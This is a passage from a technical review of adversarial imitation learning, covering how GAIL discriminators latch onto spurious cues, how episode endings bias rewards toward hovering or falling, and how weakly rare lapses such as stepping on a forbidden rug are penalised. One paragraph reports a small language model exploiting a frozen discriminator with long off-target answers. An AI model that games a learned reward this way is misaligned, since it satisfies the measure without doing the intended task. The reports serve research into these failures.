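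The researchers also tested only one feature, which they had reason to expect. They did not vary anything that the expert's reward ignores, such as which side of the ball the peg approaches from. The result shows that a discriminator can learn a reward-relevant feature, but not whether it also learns implicit behaviour.

### Cues the policy cannot change

Discriminators that work from camera images can use many more differences. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. One task is to lift a red block, and the return is the number of steps for which the task is solved, up to 200. The discriminator receives single images and no actions. In a second version, the table also holds a blue and a green block, which are irrelevant to the task.

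The table gives the best average return in the first 12 hours of training. The researchers developed TRAIL and introduced actor early stopping, which both methods use.

| | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Red block only | about 165 | about 155 |
| Two extra blocks | about 30 | about 180 |

The extra blocks had little effect on a cloned policy, but GAIL failed because its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. The positions were different in new runs, so the discriminator could identify the learner from the first image, whatever the arm did next.

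Two checks support this explanation. In one, the researchers started the learner's training runs from block positions taken from the demonstrations, which made the positions useless as a cue, and GAIL did much better. In the other, they used the discriminator to score 25 extra demonstrations held out of its training. It scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5. It classified these correct human lifts as the learner's because the blocks started in unfamiliar places.

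GAIL's return on the lifting task also dropped when the robot's gripper was a dark colour in one set of images and a light colour in the other, while TRAIL still did better than the human demonstrators.

General regularisation does not solve the problem. To reward lifting, the discriminator has to be able to locate the red block, and a network that can locate one block can locate the others. TRAIL instead uses examples of what to ignore. It collects the first ten images of each demonstration and of each of the learner's runs, when the arm has hardly done anything yet. Any difference between these two sets of early images is probably irrelevant to the task. Let $G$ be the usual discriminator objective, which is higher when the discriminator separates two sets of images well. TRAIL maximises

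$$G(\text{expert}, \text{learner}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early images} \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\text{expert early}, \text{learner early}).$$

The second term is active only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early images correctly, and it trains the discriminator to unlearn the features that let it do so.

Once the arm lifts the block as well as a person does, lifting no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator has to rely on other features. The researchers therefore stop a run early when the discriminator's score stays above its median for that run for ten consecutive steps. This keeps successful lifts rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator continues to associate them with the expert.

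Block positions and gripper colour are not implicit behaviour, because the expert does not produce them by acting. But TRAIL cannot distinguish such cues from a habit that shows in the first ten images. If the demonstrators always began by opening the gripper wide, TRAIL might remove that from the reward too. Early stopping has a similar drawback for anything the expert does after finishing the task, since the learner's data would contain few examples of it.

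### Random digits in the observations

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, trace the problem to GAIL's objective. An occupancy measure covers every part of an observation, including parts that are pure noise, and GAIL tries to match all of it. Suppose the discriminator compares pairs of consecutive observations $x_{t-1}, x_t$. With the best discriminator, the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ is then

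$$\ln\frac{p_E(x_{t-1},x_t)}{p_\pi(x_{t-1},x_t)} = \ln\frac{p_E(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}{p_\pi(x_t \mid x_{t-1})} + \ln\frac{p_E(x_{t-1})}{p_\pi(x_{t-1})},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the probabilities under the expert and the policy. The first term on the right compares what happens next, which the policy can influence. The last term compares how common the starting observation is. If that observation contains anything absent from the demonstrations, the last term is hugely negative, however well the policy acts from there.

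FORM keeps only the comparison of next observations. It trains one model to predict the expert's next observation and another to predict the learner's, and uses the difference in log-probability as the reward.

To test this, Jaegle and colleagues added 8 or 16 random binary digits to every observation in 13 simulated control tasks. The digits stayed the same throughout a run and had no effect on the task. In the 1,000 demonstrations they came from a fixed pool of patterns, but in the learner's runs any pattern could occur. Eight digits allow 256 patterns, so with a pool of ten, about 4% of the learner's runs have a pattern that also appears in the demonstrations. A discriminator could therefore be right about 98% of the time using the digits alone, without any information about the robot's movements.

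Without the digits, a state-only version of GAIL with a gradient penalty matched or beat FORM on nine of the 13 tasks. With eight digits and a pool of ten patterns, GAIL's return fell sharply, while FORM's did not. With 16 digits, GAIL already did much worse at a pool of 100 patterns, while FORM still did well on most tasks, though not on making a humanoid stand.

The change that makes FORM robust may also make it worse at capturing implicit behaviour, because the term it drops penalises being in places the expert never goes. FORM would still penalise the robot's step onto the rug, because the driver never took that step. Once the robot is on the rug, though, the reward depends on how the network extrapolates, because the model of the driver has no data on what should come next.

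### Rewards where there is no data

A discriminator can also overfit without any misleading cue. In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) plotted the entire learned reward for a simple task. The state is a random number between −1 and 1, the action is −1 or 1, and the true reward is their product, so the expert always picks the action with the same sign as the state. GAIL found the expert's policy with as few as five examples. But when the discriminator network was larger than the task needed, it gradually fitted the individual examples and gave arbitrary rewards over part of the range.

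The same researchers tested a simulated car on a straight track with obstacles placed at random in three lanes. A human driver gave a single demonstration. The score was the distance covered before a collision, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 |
| Cloning | 1,033 |
| GMMIL | 2,024 |
| Random Expert Distillation | 4,825 |
| Human driver | 7,485 |

The researchers observed that GAIL's policy would learn to avoid an obstacle and then lose the skill after the discriminator's next update. Their own method, Random Expert Distillation, cannot fail this way because it computes a fixed reward from the demonstration before training starts. It also had an extra penalty for ending a run in a situation unlike the demonstration, and it is unknown how much of its lead came from that penalty. GAIL started from the cloned policy and did not improve on it, and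 the difference between the two was within the variation between runs.

GAIL did not recover obstacle avoidance here, even though it determines the score and is therefore relevant to the reward. This result goes against the idea that GAIL reliably captures whatever the reward measures.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, give a general reason for such failures. The discriminator learns to separate the expert only from the current policy, so its output is arbitrary wherever neither has been, and a policy update can easily lead there. They tested adversarial motion priors, an adversarial method for animating humanoids whose discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states. As they added larger disturbances to recordings of human walking, the discriminator's average output fell, as it should, but individual outputs varied widely.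 On a maze task, the reward for the same step from the same square changed during training.

They also point out that adversarial methods still work about as well as alternatives with smoother rewards, and that nobody has fully explained why. In their comparison, adversarial motion priors followed the human poses more closely than NEAR on four of six movements. One possible reason is that the discriminator is continually retrained on the policy's current behaviour, so wrong rewards do not last.

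An experiment with language models supports that explanation. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that compared the two models' answers. When they trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the small model was exploiting it after about 300 updates and gave answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator. A discriminator is thus reliable only for policies close to the one it was last trained against.

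In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) deliberately looked for such gaps. They trained GAIL on film dialogue, where the state is one line and the action is a reply of up to five tokens (words or punctuation marks). They then gave the discriminator random five-token strings. Most got a low reward, but a few nonsensical ones got a high reward.

This is unsurprising, because a vocabulary of 1,929 tokens allows about 27 quadrillion strings of five and the training data contained some thousands of exchanges, so the discriminator had to extrapolate for almost every string. Among the policy's own replies, one of the best rewarded was "ok what ? she good ?" and one of the worst was a row of three question marks. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that the discriminator rewarded replies for containing both words and punctuation. They show only a handful of examples and do not say what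 share of the random strings did well, so the study establishes that random strings can do well but not how often they do.

### The cheapest difference

All these findings fit the principle that the discriminator learns whatever most easily separates the expert's data from the policy's at that point in training. Its objective doesn't refer to the task, so it learns what the reward measures only while poor performance is the easiest difference to detect.

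The robot and the rug show how this changes during training. Suppose the discriminator judges whole runs by a single yes-or-no question and sees equal numbers of runs from the driver and the robot. The driver always reaches the charger, always keeps off the rug and made all the recordings in daylight. The robot practises at night. It crosses the rug in 20% of its runs throughout, but its success at reaching the charger rises from 10% to 98%. The questions then have the following accuracy:

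| Question | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run reach the charger? | 95% | 51% |
| Did it keep off the rug? | 60% | 60% |
| Was it daylight? | 100% | 100% |

If we set aside the daylight for now, reaching the charger is the best cue early in training, so the discriminator's reward resembles the task's. Once the robot has nearly mastered the task, the rug becomes the best cue, and the reward should start to favour going round it. On this account, the robot learns implicit behaviour after the reward-relevant features, and adversarial training has no built-in tendency to miss it.

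If the discriminator can detect daylight, this never happens. It separates the two sets perfectly from the start, and every run by the robot gets the same low reward, whether or not it crosses the rug. Żołna and colleagues make the same point about block positions, arguing that as the learner improves, the relevant features become less informative and the discriminator relies more on irrelevant ones. Rare lapses are also a weak cue. If the robot crosses the rug in only one run out of forty, a discriminator that uses only the rug to tell the two sets apart is right 51% of the time, so it gains very little by learning that feature.

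A cue also has to be easy for the discriminator to compute. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix faulty programs, using 22,000 human-written fixes as demonstrations. With a reward from the discriminator alone, the model made small edits like a person's but did not fix more programs correctly. With a reward only for passing tests, it fixed more programs but rewrote them from scratch, despite instructions not to. When they multiplied the two rewards, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

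The discriminator alone taught edit size, the implicit behaviour, but missed correctness, the reward-relevant feature. Critics of GAIL usually expect the reverse. Damani and colleagues explain that edit size is visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness can only be inferred from them. To use correctness as a cue, the discriminator would have had to work out what each program does.

Researchers can influence what the discriminator learns by choosing its inputs, but it can't detect habits that those inputs leave out. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement. They argue that the discriminator captured the dog's gait but missed how its legs absorb impacts. When they added a hand-written reward for absorbing impacts, the robot used 18%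 less energy per distance at 1 metre per second on flat ground, but only 3% less at 2 metres per second. These savings are only indirect evidence for their argument, because a reward for efficient movement could save energy whether or not the dog moves that way, and they did not measure how well the dog absorbs impacts.

### Probing a discriminator

The discriminator's accuracy is the easiest thing to measure and says little about what it has learned. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large robot-control model to put objects on a plate by imitating a better model. Before adversarial training, it succeeded in 26.2% of tests. The table shows four of their configurations:

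| Discriminator's inputs | Accuracy | Policy's learning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions, heavy training | close to 99.8% | at most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
| States and actions, lighter training | 70–80% | at most 0.00001 | about 26% |
| Joint positions only | about 78% | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| Joint positions only | not given | 0.00005 | 68.8% |

The nearly perfect discriminator, which may have relied on details of the actions, taught the policy nothing useful. A weaker one did no better until the policy's learning rate went up, so the fault had been at least partly in the policy updates. A researcher who looked only at the third row might wrongly have blamed the discriminator's features. (Further training with more updates per batch raised success to 76.6%.)

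Diwan and colleagues also measured accuracy by pausing a walking policy's updates at three points and retraining the discriminator against it. The last point was after 5 million of the 60 million steps in a full training run. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates each time, so some difference between the expert and the policy remained at all three points. That difference could have been a missing habit or just a slight tremor in one joint. The test also did not cover the end of training, when the two may be harder to separate.

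Varying one feature at a time, as in the Klask study, shows more specifically which features the discriminator has learned. To test for implicit behaviour, researchers would have to vary both features the reward measures and features it doesn't, and compare the size and direction of the discriminator's responses. The altered states also have to be physically possible. If a test moves the peg through a wall, the discriminator's output is as uninformative as it is for random strings of words.

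The result of the test also depends on when the discriminator was saved. The discriminator changes throughout training, and the final version responds mainly to the remaining differences between the policy and the demonstrations. If the robot learned halfway through training to go round the rug, the final version may no longer react to the rug, and testing it alone would wrongly suggest that earlier versions didn't either. Saving copies throughout training and testing those as well avoids this.

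The most convincing way to test whether a cue affected the policy is to remove it and train again, as Żołna and colleagues did when they gave the learner the same starting positions as the expert. Tests of the discriminator alone cannot establish this.

Such experiments also need a comparison with a reward that carries no information about behaviour, because otherwise a researcher could credit the discriminator with behaviour that the policy would have shown anyway. Żołna and colleagues gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every learner image a reward of 0. Their learner, which also had the demonstrations in its memory of past experience, still reached about half of TRAIL's return on the simple lifting task. Zhu and Wang rewarded their policy with random noise, and its success rate during practice peaked at 42%.

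## Reaching a specific location

A reward that is the same for every state and action carries no information about the expert, but it still affects a policy that can make its runs longer or shorter. In many tasks that involve reaching a location, the run ends on arrival. Because GAIL gives a reward at every step, a robot next to its charger may collect more total reward by staying there than by docking.

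### Why hovering can pay better than arriving

Suppose the driver's route to the charger takes 20 steps and the run ends there. If the robot matches the driver perfectly, $D$ is 0.5 at every step and the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the whole run earns

$$0.69 \times (1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{19}) = 0.69 \times 18.2 \approx 12.6.$$

Suppose the robot stops one square short and moves back and forth forever, and the discriminator gives this only a 20% probability of being the driver's behaviour. Each step earns $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22, for a discounted total of about 22. Hovering earns more than reaching the destination until $D$ falls below 0.12. Retraining the discriminator may push $D$ that low, but the robot can then hover on another square where $D$ is still higher.

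With $\ln D$, every step costs something, so ending the run early saves money. That helps a robot looking for its charger and harms one that has to stay on its feet. The table gives the discounted totals for both tasks:

| Behaviour | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ | $\ln D$ | $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the charger in 20 steps | 0.5 | 12.6 | −12.6 | 0 |
| Hovers beside the charger for ever | 0.2 | 22.3 | −160.9 | −138.6 |
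| Walks like the expert for ever | 0.5 | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| Falls over after ten steps | 0.1 | 1.0 | −22.0 | −21.0 |

With $\ln D$ as the reward, a perfect walker scores lower than one that falls over at once. Using $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ ranks both pairs correctly, but only once the robot can already behave like the expert. An untrained walker is easy to tell apart from the expert, so $D$ might be 0.1 whatever the walker does. Staying up for ever would then give a total reward of about $-220$, and falling after ten steps would give $-21$, so at this stage the policy learns to fall.

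This is consistent with the result that a perfect match is the ideal solution, because that result applies to occupancy measures expressed as shares of time that add up to 1. When runs can end, the total weight of an occupancy measure is the discounted length of the run, which is 18.2 for the driver and 100 for the hovering robot. Adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies rank if they all have the same total weight. If the totals differ, a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one favours shorter runs.

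A related error occurs in reinforcement learning without demonstrations. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies robots that learn to reach goals in tasks where a failure ends the run. The standard method compares how often different future states occur but ignores the weight lost when a run ends early, so it overestimates the value of risky behaviour. Correcting for this loss improved both survival and goal-reaching.

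### A reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced GAIL's problem to the usual reinforcement learning convention of counting all reward after the end of a run as 0. This is harmless when a person designs the reward with the convention in mind. But a discriminator's reward may be positive everywhere, which makes 0 the worst possible value, or negative everywhere, which makes 0 the best.

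Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The learner returns once from the second state to the first before going on to the goal. The best discriminator gives this backward step a reward of 0, since the expert never takes it. Each step from the first state to the second earns 0.69, and the step to the goal earns 1.10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner's route earns 2.44 and the expert's 1.78. The expert's route earns more only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73, and at that level a reward ten steps away counts for 4% of its value.

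Their repair is the absorbing state. Every finished run remains in it for ever, and the discriminator compares those steps too. In practice, the state gets one extra input, which is 1 after the end and 0 before it, and all other inputs are set to 0 after the end. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and each step in the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, finishing the run is then worth

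$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

A robot that matches the driver now earns 0.69 per step forever, a discounted total of 69.3, however short its route, while the hovering robot still gets 22.3 in total. The actual incentive to arrive is even stronger, because every demonstration ends in an absorbing state and the data from a robot that never arrives contains none, so $D$ is close to 1 in those states.

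For a walking robot, the same change instead discourages ending a run. If the expert never falls, the demonstrations contain no absorbing state, so $D$ is close to 0 in that state and a fall leads to the lowest possible reward at every later step. The designer doesn't have to specify whether ending a run is good or bad, because the demonstrations contain that information.

Two experiments show how large the bias can be. In the first, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the simulated hopper received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed upright. Without using any demonstrations, it reached a return of about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and higher than a cloned policy's.

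In the second, a simulated robot arm had to touch a given block as quickly as possible or push one block up against another. People provided 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely. The full method, called DAC, soon learned to imitate the demonstrators. However, Kostrikov and colleagues describe DAC with the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, so this comparison may have changed the reward form as well as adding the absorbing state.

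### Runs that can end in several ways

An absorbing state looks the same however the run ended. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested whether this matters on five small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the run. The other three also have wrong endings:

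- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red door counts.
- In RedBlueDoors, the robot should open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the run either way.
- In DistShift, the run ends at the goal or in lava.

The table shows the share of 60 test runs that succeeded. The two constant rewards are what a discriminator stuck at 0.5 would give.

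| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\ln D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

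With the reward from the 2016 algorithm, the robot almost never reached its goal, even in an empty room, and the runs lasted until the time limit. With a constant penalty alone, it reached the goal in the empty room every time, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation.

DAC scores 0.26 on GoToDoor, the same as a robot that opens a door at random. At $D = 0.5$, the absorbing state is worth about 69 under $-\ln(1-D)$ whichever door the robot opened, whereas walking to the wrong door loses at most 0.69 for each step that doesn't match the demonstrations. The correct door still earns more, but the difference is small compared with the total. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state might help. Jena and colleagues instead recommend the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Its lead over $\ln D$ is modest, at two runs out of 60 on GoToDoor and about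 seven on DistShift.

### An apparent contradiction

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward forms on six simulated control tasks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The table shows results for four of the forms, with five demonstrations and PPO as the learning algorithm. A score of 1 equals the expert's return.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker | Ant | BipedalWalker |
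|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| $\ln D$ | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| $e^D$ | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 |

The always-positive reward worked on every task, while the supposedly unbiased difference reward failed on three. Wang suggests that the bias towards long runs may be less widespread than people had thought.

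The tasks may explain this more simply. HalfCheetah and Reacher have runs of fixed length, and all eight forms scored within 0.04 of one another on them. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the run, so a bias towards long runs helps. Wang's results therefore show that time penalties are harmful when a robot has to stay upright, which Kostrikov and colleagues had also found. They are weak evidence about tasks in which the robot should finish quickly.

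The reward $e^D$ shows that a positive sign is not enough either. It lies between 1 and 2.72, so even behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's earns at least 1 per step. Wang suspects that this spoils early training. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the difference form did very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm.

### Tests that cannot detect the problem

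What a policy learns from a reward without any information depends on what ends the run:

| What ends the run | Constant positive reward | Constant negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clock | Nothing | Nothing |
| A fall | To stay up, as it should | To fall quickly |
| Arrival at the goal | To hover | To arrive quickly, as it should |
| Arrival or a failure | To avoid both | To take the nearest ending |

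A benchmark in the first row can't reveal a bias caused by episode endings. In the second and third rows, a method can score well because its reward happens to have the right sign. Most of the running tasks that established GAIL's reputation are in the second row, so its scores on them don't show that the same algorithm may avoid entering a goal.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning programs, describes variable run lengths as harmful for evaluation. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a hilltop, and CartPole, where a pole must not fall over, an algorithm only has to get the sign of the reward right. The library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL on a task with variable run lengths, unless they override the check. The documentation adds that absorbing states only let every algorithm equally exploit the information that endings give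 away, rather than removing it.

However, fixed lengths badly hurt performance in a set of miniature arcade games, so Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let those runs end naturally and used runs of 1,000 steps only for the MuJoCo robots. They had a language model propose new reward forms and kept those that brought the learner's states closest to the expert's. The resulting form beat four existing ones on games and robots that the search had not used. But the search ran on a version of Space Invaders, in which being hit ends the run, and of the four forms it started from, the always-positive $-\ln(1-D)$ did best. The search may therefore have partly optimised for a preference for long runs.

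A fixed episode length also removes the difficulty that a delivery robot or a robot arm faces in use, where finishing ends the job. For such tasks, constant rewards like those in Jena and colleagues' table are an easy baseline to run.

The bias is a greater risk to reaching the charger, which the reward depends on, than to the driver's implicit behaviour of visiting the window on the way. Visiting the window doesn't end the run, so the robot loses no future reward by going there, and putting off charging gives it more time to do so. In all of these experiments, however, the location is the task's own goal, so they provide only indirect evidence about places that the reward ignores, such as the window.

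### Goals beyond the demonstrations

A robot may also have to reach places where no demonstration ended. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) gave both the policy and the discriminator the goal as an extra input. They used 20 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks: moving a point through four rooms with narrow openings, pushing a block, picking up a block, and stacking two blocks. They scored the policy by the share of all feasible goals it could reach.

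Plain GAIL improved quickly and then levelled off. Ding and colleagues explain that its practice runs carry no information about the task, so once the policy has learned what the demonstrations contain, it can't extend this to goals further away.

Their remedy combines GAIL with *hindsight relabelling*. If the robot aims for one place and ends up in another, the algorithm also stores the run as a successful attempt to reach the second place. With $g$ the goal and $s'$ the next state, the reward is

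$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = g] + \delta \ln D(s,a,g),$$

where the first part pays 1 for reaching the goal and $\delta$ starts at 0.1. The combination, goalGAIL, reached more goals than GAIL and learned much faster than hindsight relabelling alone. It also coped with poor demonstrators. When the expert chose random actions up to half the time, cloning hardly helped, but the discriminator still did, possibly because it can reward any movement in roughly the right direction.

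The gain in coverage comes from adding a task reward, which favours the shortest route. In the room with the rug, the robot arrives two steps sooner if it drives straight over the rug, so the first part of the formula rewards a route the driver habitually avoids. Ding and colleagues also relabel the demonstrations, treating every state along the way as a goal the expert was heading for. They assume the expert always takes the fastest path, which is untrue of a driver who goes round a rug.

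Whether to keep such a detour depends on why the expert took it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with demonstrators whose controls are so restrictive that the robot could do better without them. It starts from a method that estimates how close each state is to the goal and rewards the robot for getting closer, whatever actions the expert took. According to the paper, this method gives a low value to every state outside the demonstrations, which discourages shortcuts. Those low values would be useful if the shortcut crossed the rug, because they would discourage the robot from taking it.

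### Discriminators built from diffusion models

Several recent methods try to improve generalisation by changing the discriminator. A *diffusion model* learns to remove artificial noise from data, and it does this best for data like those it has seen. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add noise to a state-action pair and have the model remove it twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". If $L_E$ and $L_\pi$ are the two errors, then

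$$D = \frac{e^{-L_E}}{e^{-L_E} + e^{-L_\pi}}, \qquad \ln D - \ln(1-D) = L_\pi - L_E.$$

The reward therefore measures how much better the model removes the noise when given the expert label. Lai and colleagues call the method DRAIL and tested it on four goal-reaching tasks: navigating a maze, pushing a block to a mark, turning a block in a simulated hand and walking a simulated ant to a point five metres away. It matched or beat GAIL, behavioural cloning and the other methods they tried.

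The difference is clearest in the block-pushing task. The researchers doubled the random variation in starting positions and goals from the level in the demonstrations. DRAIL still succeeded in over 95% of runs, against about 79% for the best alternative, a cloned policy that also used a diffusion model. When they cut the data from 20,311 state-action pairs to 2,000, DRAIL stayed above 80%, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%.

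"Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning" (DRAIL) also plots the discriminators' outputs on a simple one-dimensional problem. GAIL's output was high only in a narrow band around the demonstrations, whereas DRAIL's fell off gradually, so it could still guide a policy that had strayed. A gradual slope helps a policy find a goal, but it could be a drawback where the exact position matters, because a near miss then gets almost as much reward as a hit. Success rates alone don't measure this effect.

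*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses a similar discriminator for a robot that walks and handles objects, but returns to the always-positive reward $-\ln(1-D)$. *SD2AIL* (2025) also uses the diffusion model in its discriminator to generate more demonstrations. Neither change deals with how runs end, so a method with a better discriminator may still need an absorbing state.

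### Near the object but not at it

In *Learning Robotic Arm Control From Demonstration*, Zamora, Raga and Candare (2025) measured how close a policy gets to its target as well as how often it succeeds. A simulated arm had to pick up a medicine bottle from a random position and put it down in a marked zone. A person recorded 500 demonstrations with a joystick, which gave about 141,000 state-action pairs. The researchers then tested a policy trained with GAIL and one trained with behavioural cloning in batches of 50, 100 and 150 runs.

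| | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest distance to the bottle, by batch | 0.129, 0.133 and 0.133 m | 0.241, 0.232 and 0.269 m |
| Runs that came within 0.10 m | 18 of 300 | 33 of 300 |
| Runs that came within 0.06 m | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Completed tasks | 0 | 0 |

GAIL typically got about twice as close to the bottle as cloning did, but cloning came within grasping range more often. Cloning's results were widely scattered, so a few runs went right up to the bottle, while GAIL's results clustered just outside grasping range. Which method ranks higher can therefore depend on whether they are compared by median distance or by a success threshold. Neither method consistently got within 0.06 metres, the best distance for a grasp. In one run, GAIL's arm lifted the bottle, carried it a short way and set it down in the wrong zone, which the automatic scoring counted as a failure.

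Stopping just short of the target looks like the hovering that an always-positive reward encourages, but an imprecise policy would produce the same distances. It is less likely that the discriminator couldn't detect the gap, because it received the action and a 23-number state that included the distance between gripper and bottle, and the gripper is at the bottle for much of every demonstration.

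This study is too small to support a general ranking. The results appear to come from one trained policy per method, so the very low p-values show only that these two policies differ. The researchers also scaled the data differently for each method. Chance is a more natural explanation for the clone's drop from 14% to 8% within grasping range than the researchers' reading of it as a decline over longer testing, because a fixed policy doesn't change during testing.

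Cloning also outperformed GAIL in an older study of simulated crowds. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation*, trained pedestrians on 4,000 small random scenes, using a standard physics-based model of walking as the expert. They then placed between 10 and 50 of these pedestrians in six unfamiliar scenes, such as a room with a single narrow exit. Most pedestrians trained by cloning got out, but only a few trained with GAIL did, and slowly. The other GAIL pedestrians wandered near the doorway until time ran out.

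Qiao and colleagues suggest that GAIL ties the policy to its training environments, because an occupancy measure depends on the layout as well as on the walker's choices. The reward could also explain the result. They used the always-positive reward from 2016, and if runs ended on arrival, a walker would have received more reward for wandering by the door than for leaving. Adding an absorbing state would help distinguish the two explanations.

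The advantage of cloning did not fully carry over to recordings of real pedestrians in a railway station. There, the GAIL policy trained on the random scenes had the best average rank of five policies, barely ahead of a clone trained on isolated snapshots of pedestrians. The clone trained on the same scenes as GAIL ranked last.

In the six simulated scenes, GAIL's pedestrians ranked best on one measure, the number of collisions with walls and other obstacles. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians' caution, since pedestrians who never go through a doorway have fewer chances to hit its frame.

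## Avoiding a region

GAIL's only evidence that a region is off limits is that the policy sometimes goes there and the expert never does. If each visit is short, this evidence is weak, even when the policy enters the region in every run.

### One step in fifty

Suppose the robot patrols its room in runs of 50 steps and matches the driver except that it spends one step of every run on the rug. Every run breaks the driver's rule, so the constraint violation rate (the share of trajectories that enter the forbidden region) is 100%.

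The discriminator scores single state-action pairs, which makes the lapse hard to detect, whereas a classifier given whole runs could be right every time. On the rug, the best discriminator outputs 0. Everywhere else, the robot's share of time is 0.98 times the driver's, so the best output is 1/1.98, or 0.505. Given equal numbers of pairs from both, it correctly classifies all the driver's pairs but only the 2% of the robot's pairs that are on the rug, so it is right 51% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.014, about 1% of its maximum.

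With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, the robot gets 0 for a step on the rug and 0.703 for a step elsewhere. A run that stays off the rug totals 35.2, and a run with one step on it totals 34.5, which is 2% less. A real network rarely outputs exactly 0, so the table shows how much less reward the robot gets for a step on the rug than for a step elsewhere at three outputs.

| $D$ on the rug | $-\ln(1-D)$ | $\ln D$ | $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ |
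|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 2.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.92 | 4.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 8.53 | 9.23 |

Only $-\ln(1-D)$ puts a ceiling on the cost, here 0.70.

A 2% loss of reward gives the robot only a weak incentive to avoid the rug, but it could still learn to do so. Staying off the rug brings more reward, and nothing in the discriminator's reward favours going there. If the totals of different runs varied by a standard deviation of 2 for unrelated reasons, about 65 runs with the lapse and 65 without it would be enough to make the difference of 0.70 twice its standard error. One of Ho and Ermon's training rounds, with 50,000 state-action pairs, would contain 1,000 runs of this length.

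The discriminator is the more likely point of failure. Learning about the rug improves its objective by only 0.014, so a slightly odd wheel speed on every step could easily affect its training more. The robot may also stay on the rug if the detour takes it through places where it matches the driver so poorly that it loses more than 0.70.

The pressure to avoid a region also depends on what fraction of the run the robot spends in it. In the original task, the robot would lose more than half its reward by driving straight over the rug to the charger. In a run of 1,000 steps, a single step in the forbidden region reduces the reward by only 0.1%.

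### Telling a forbidden place from an unvisited one

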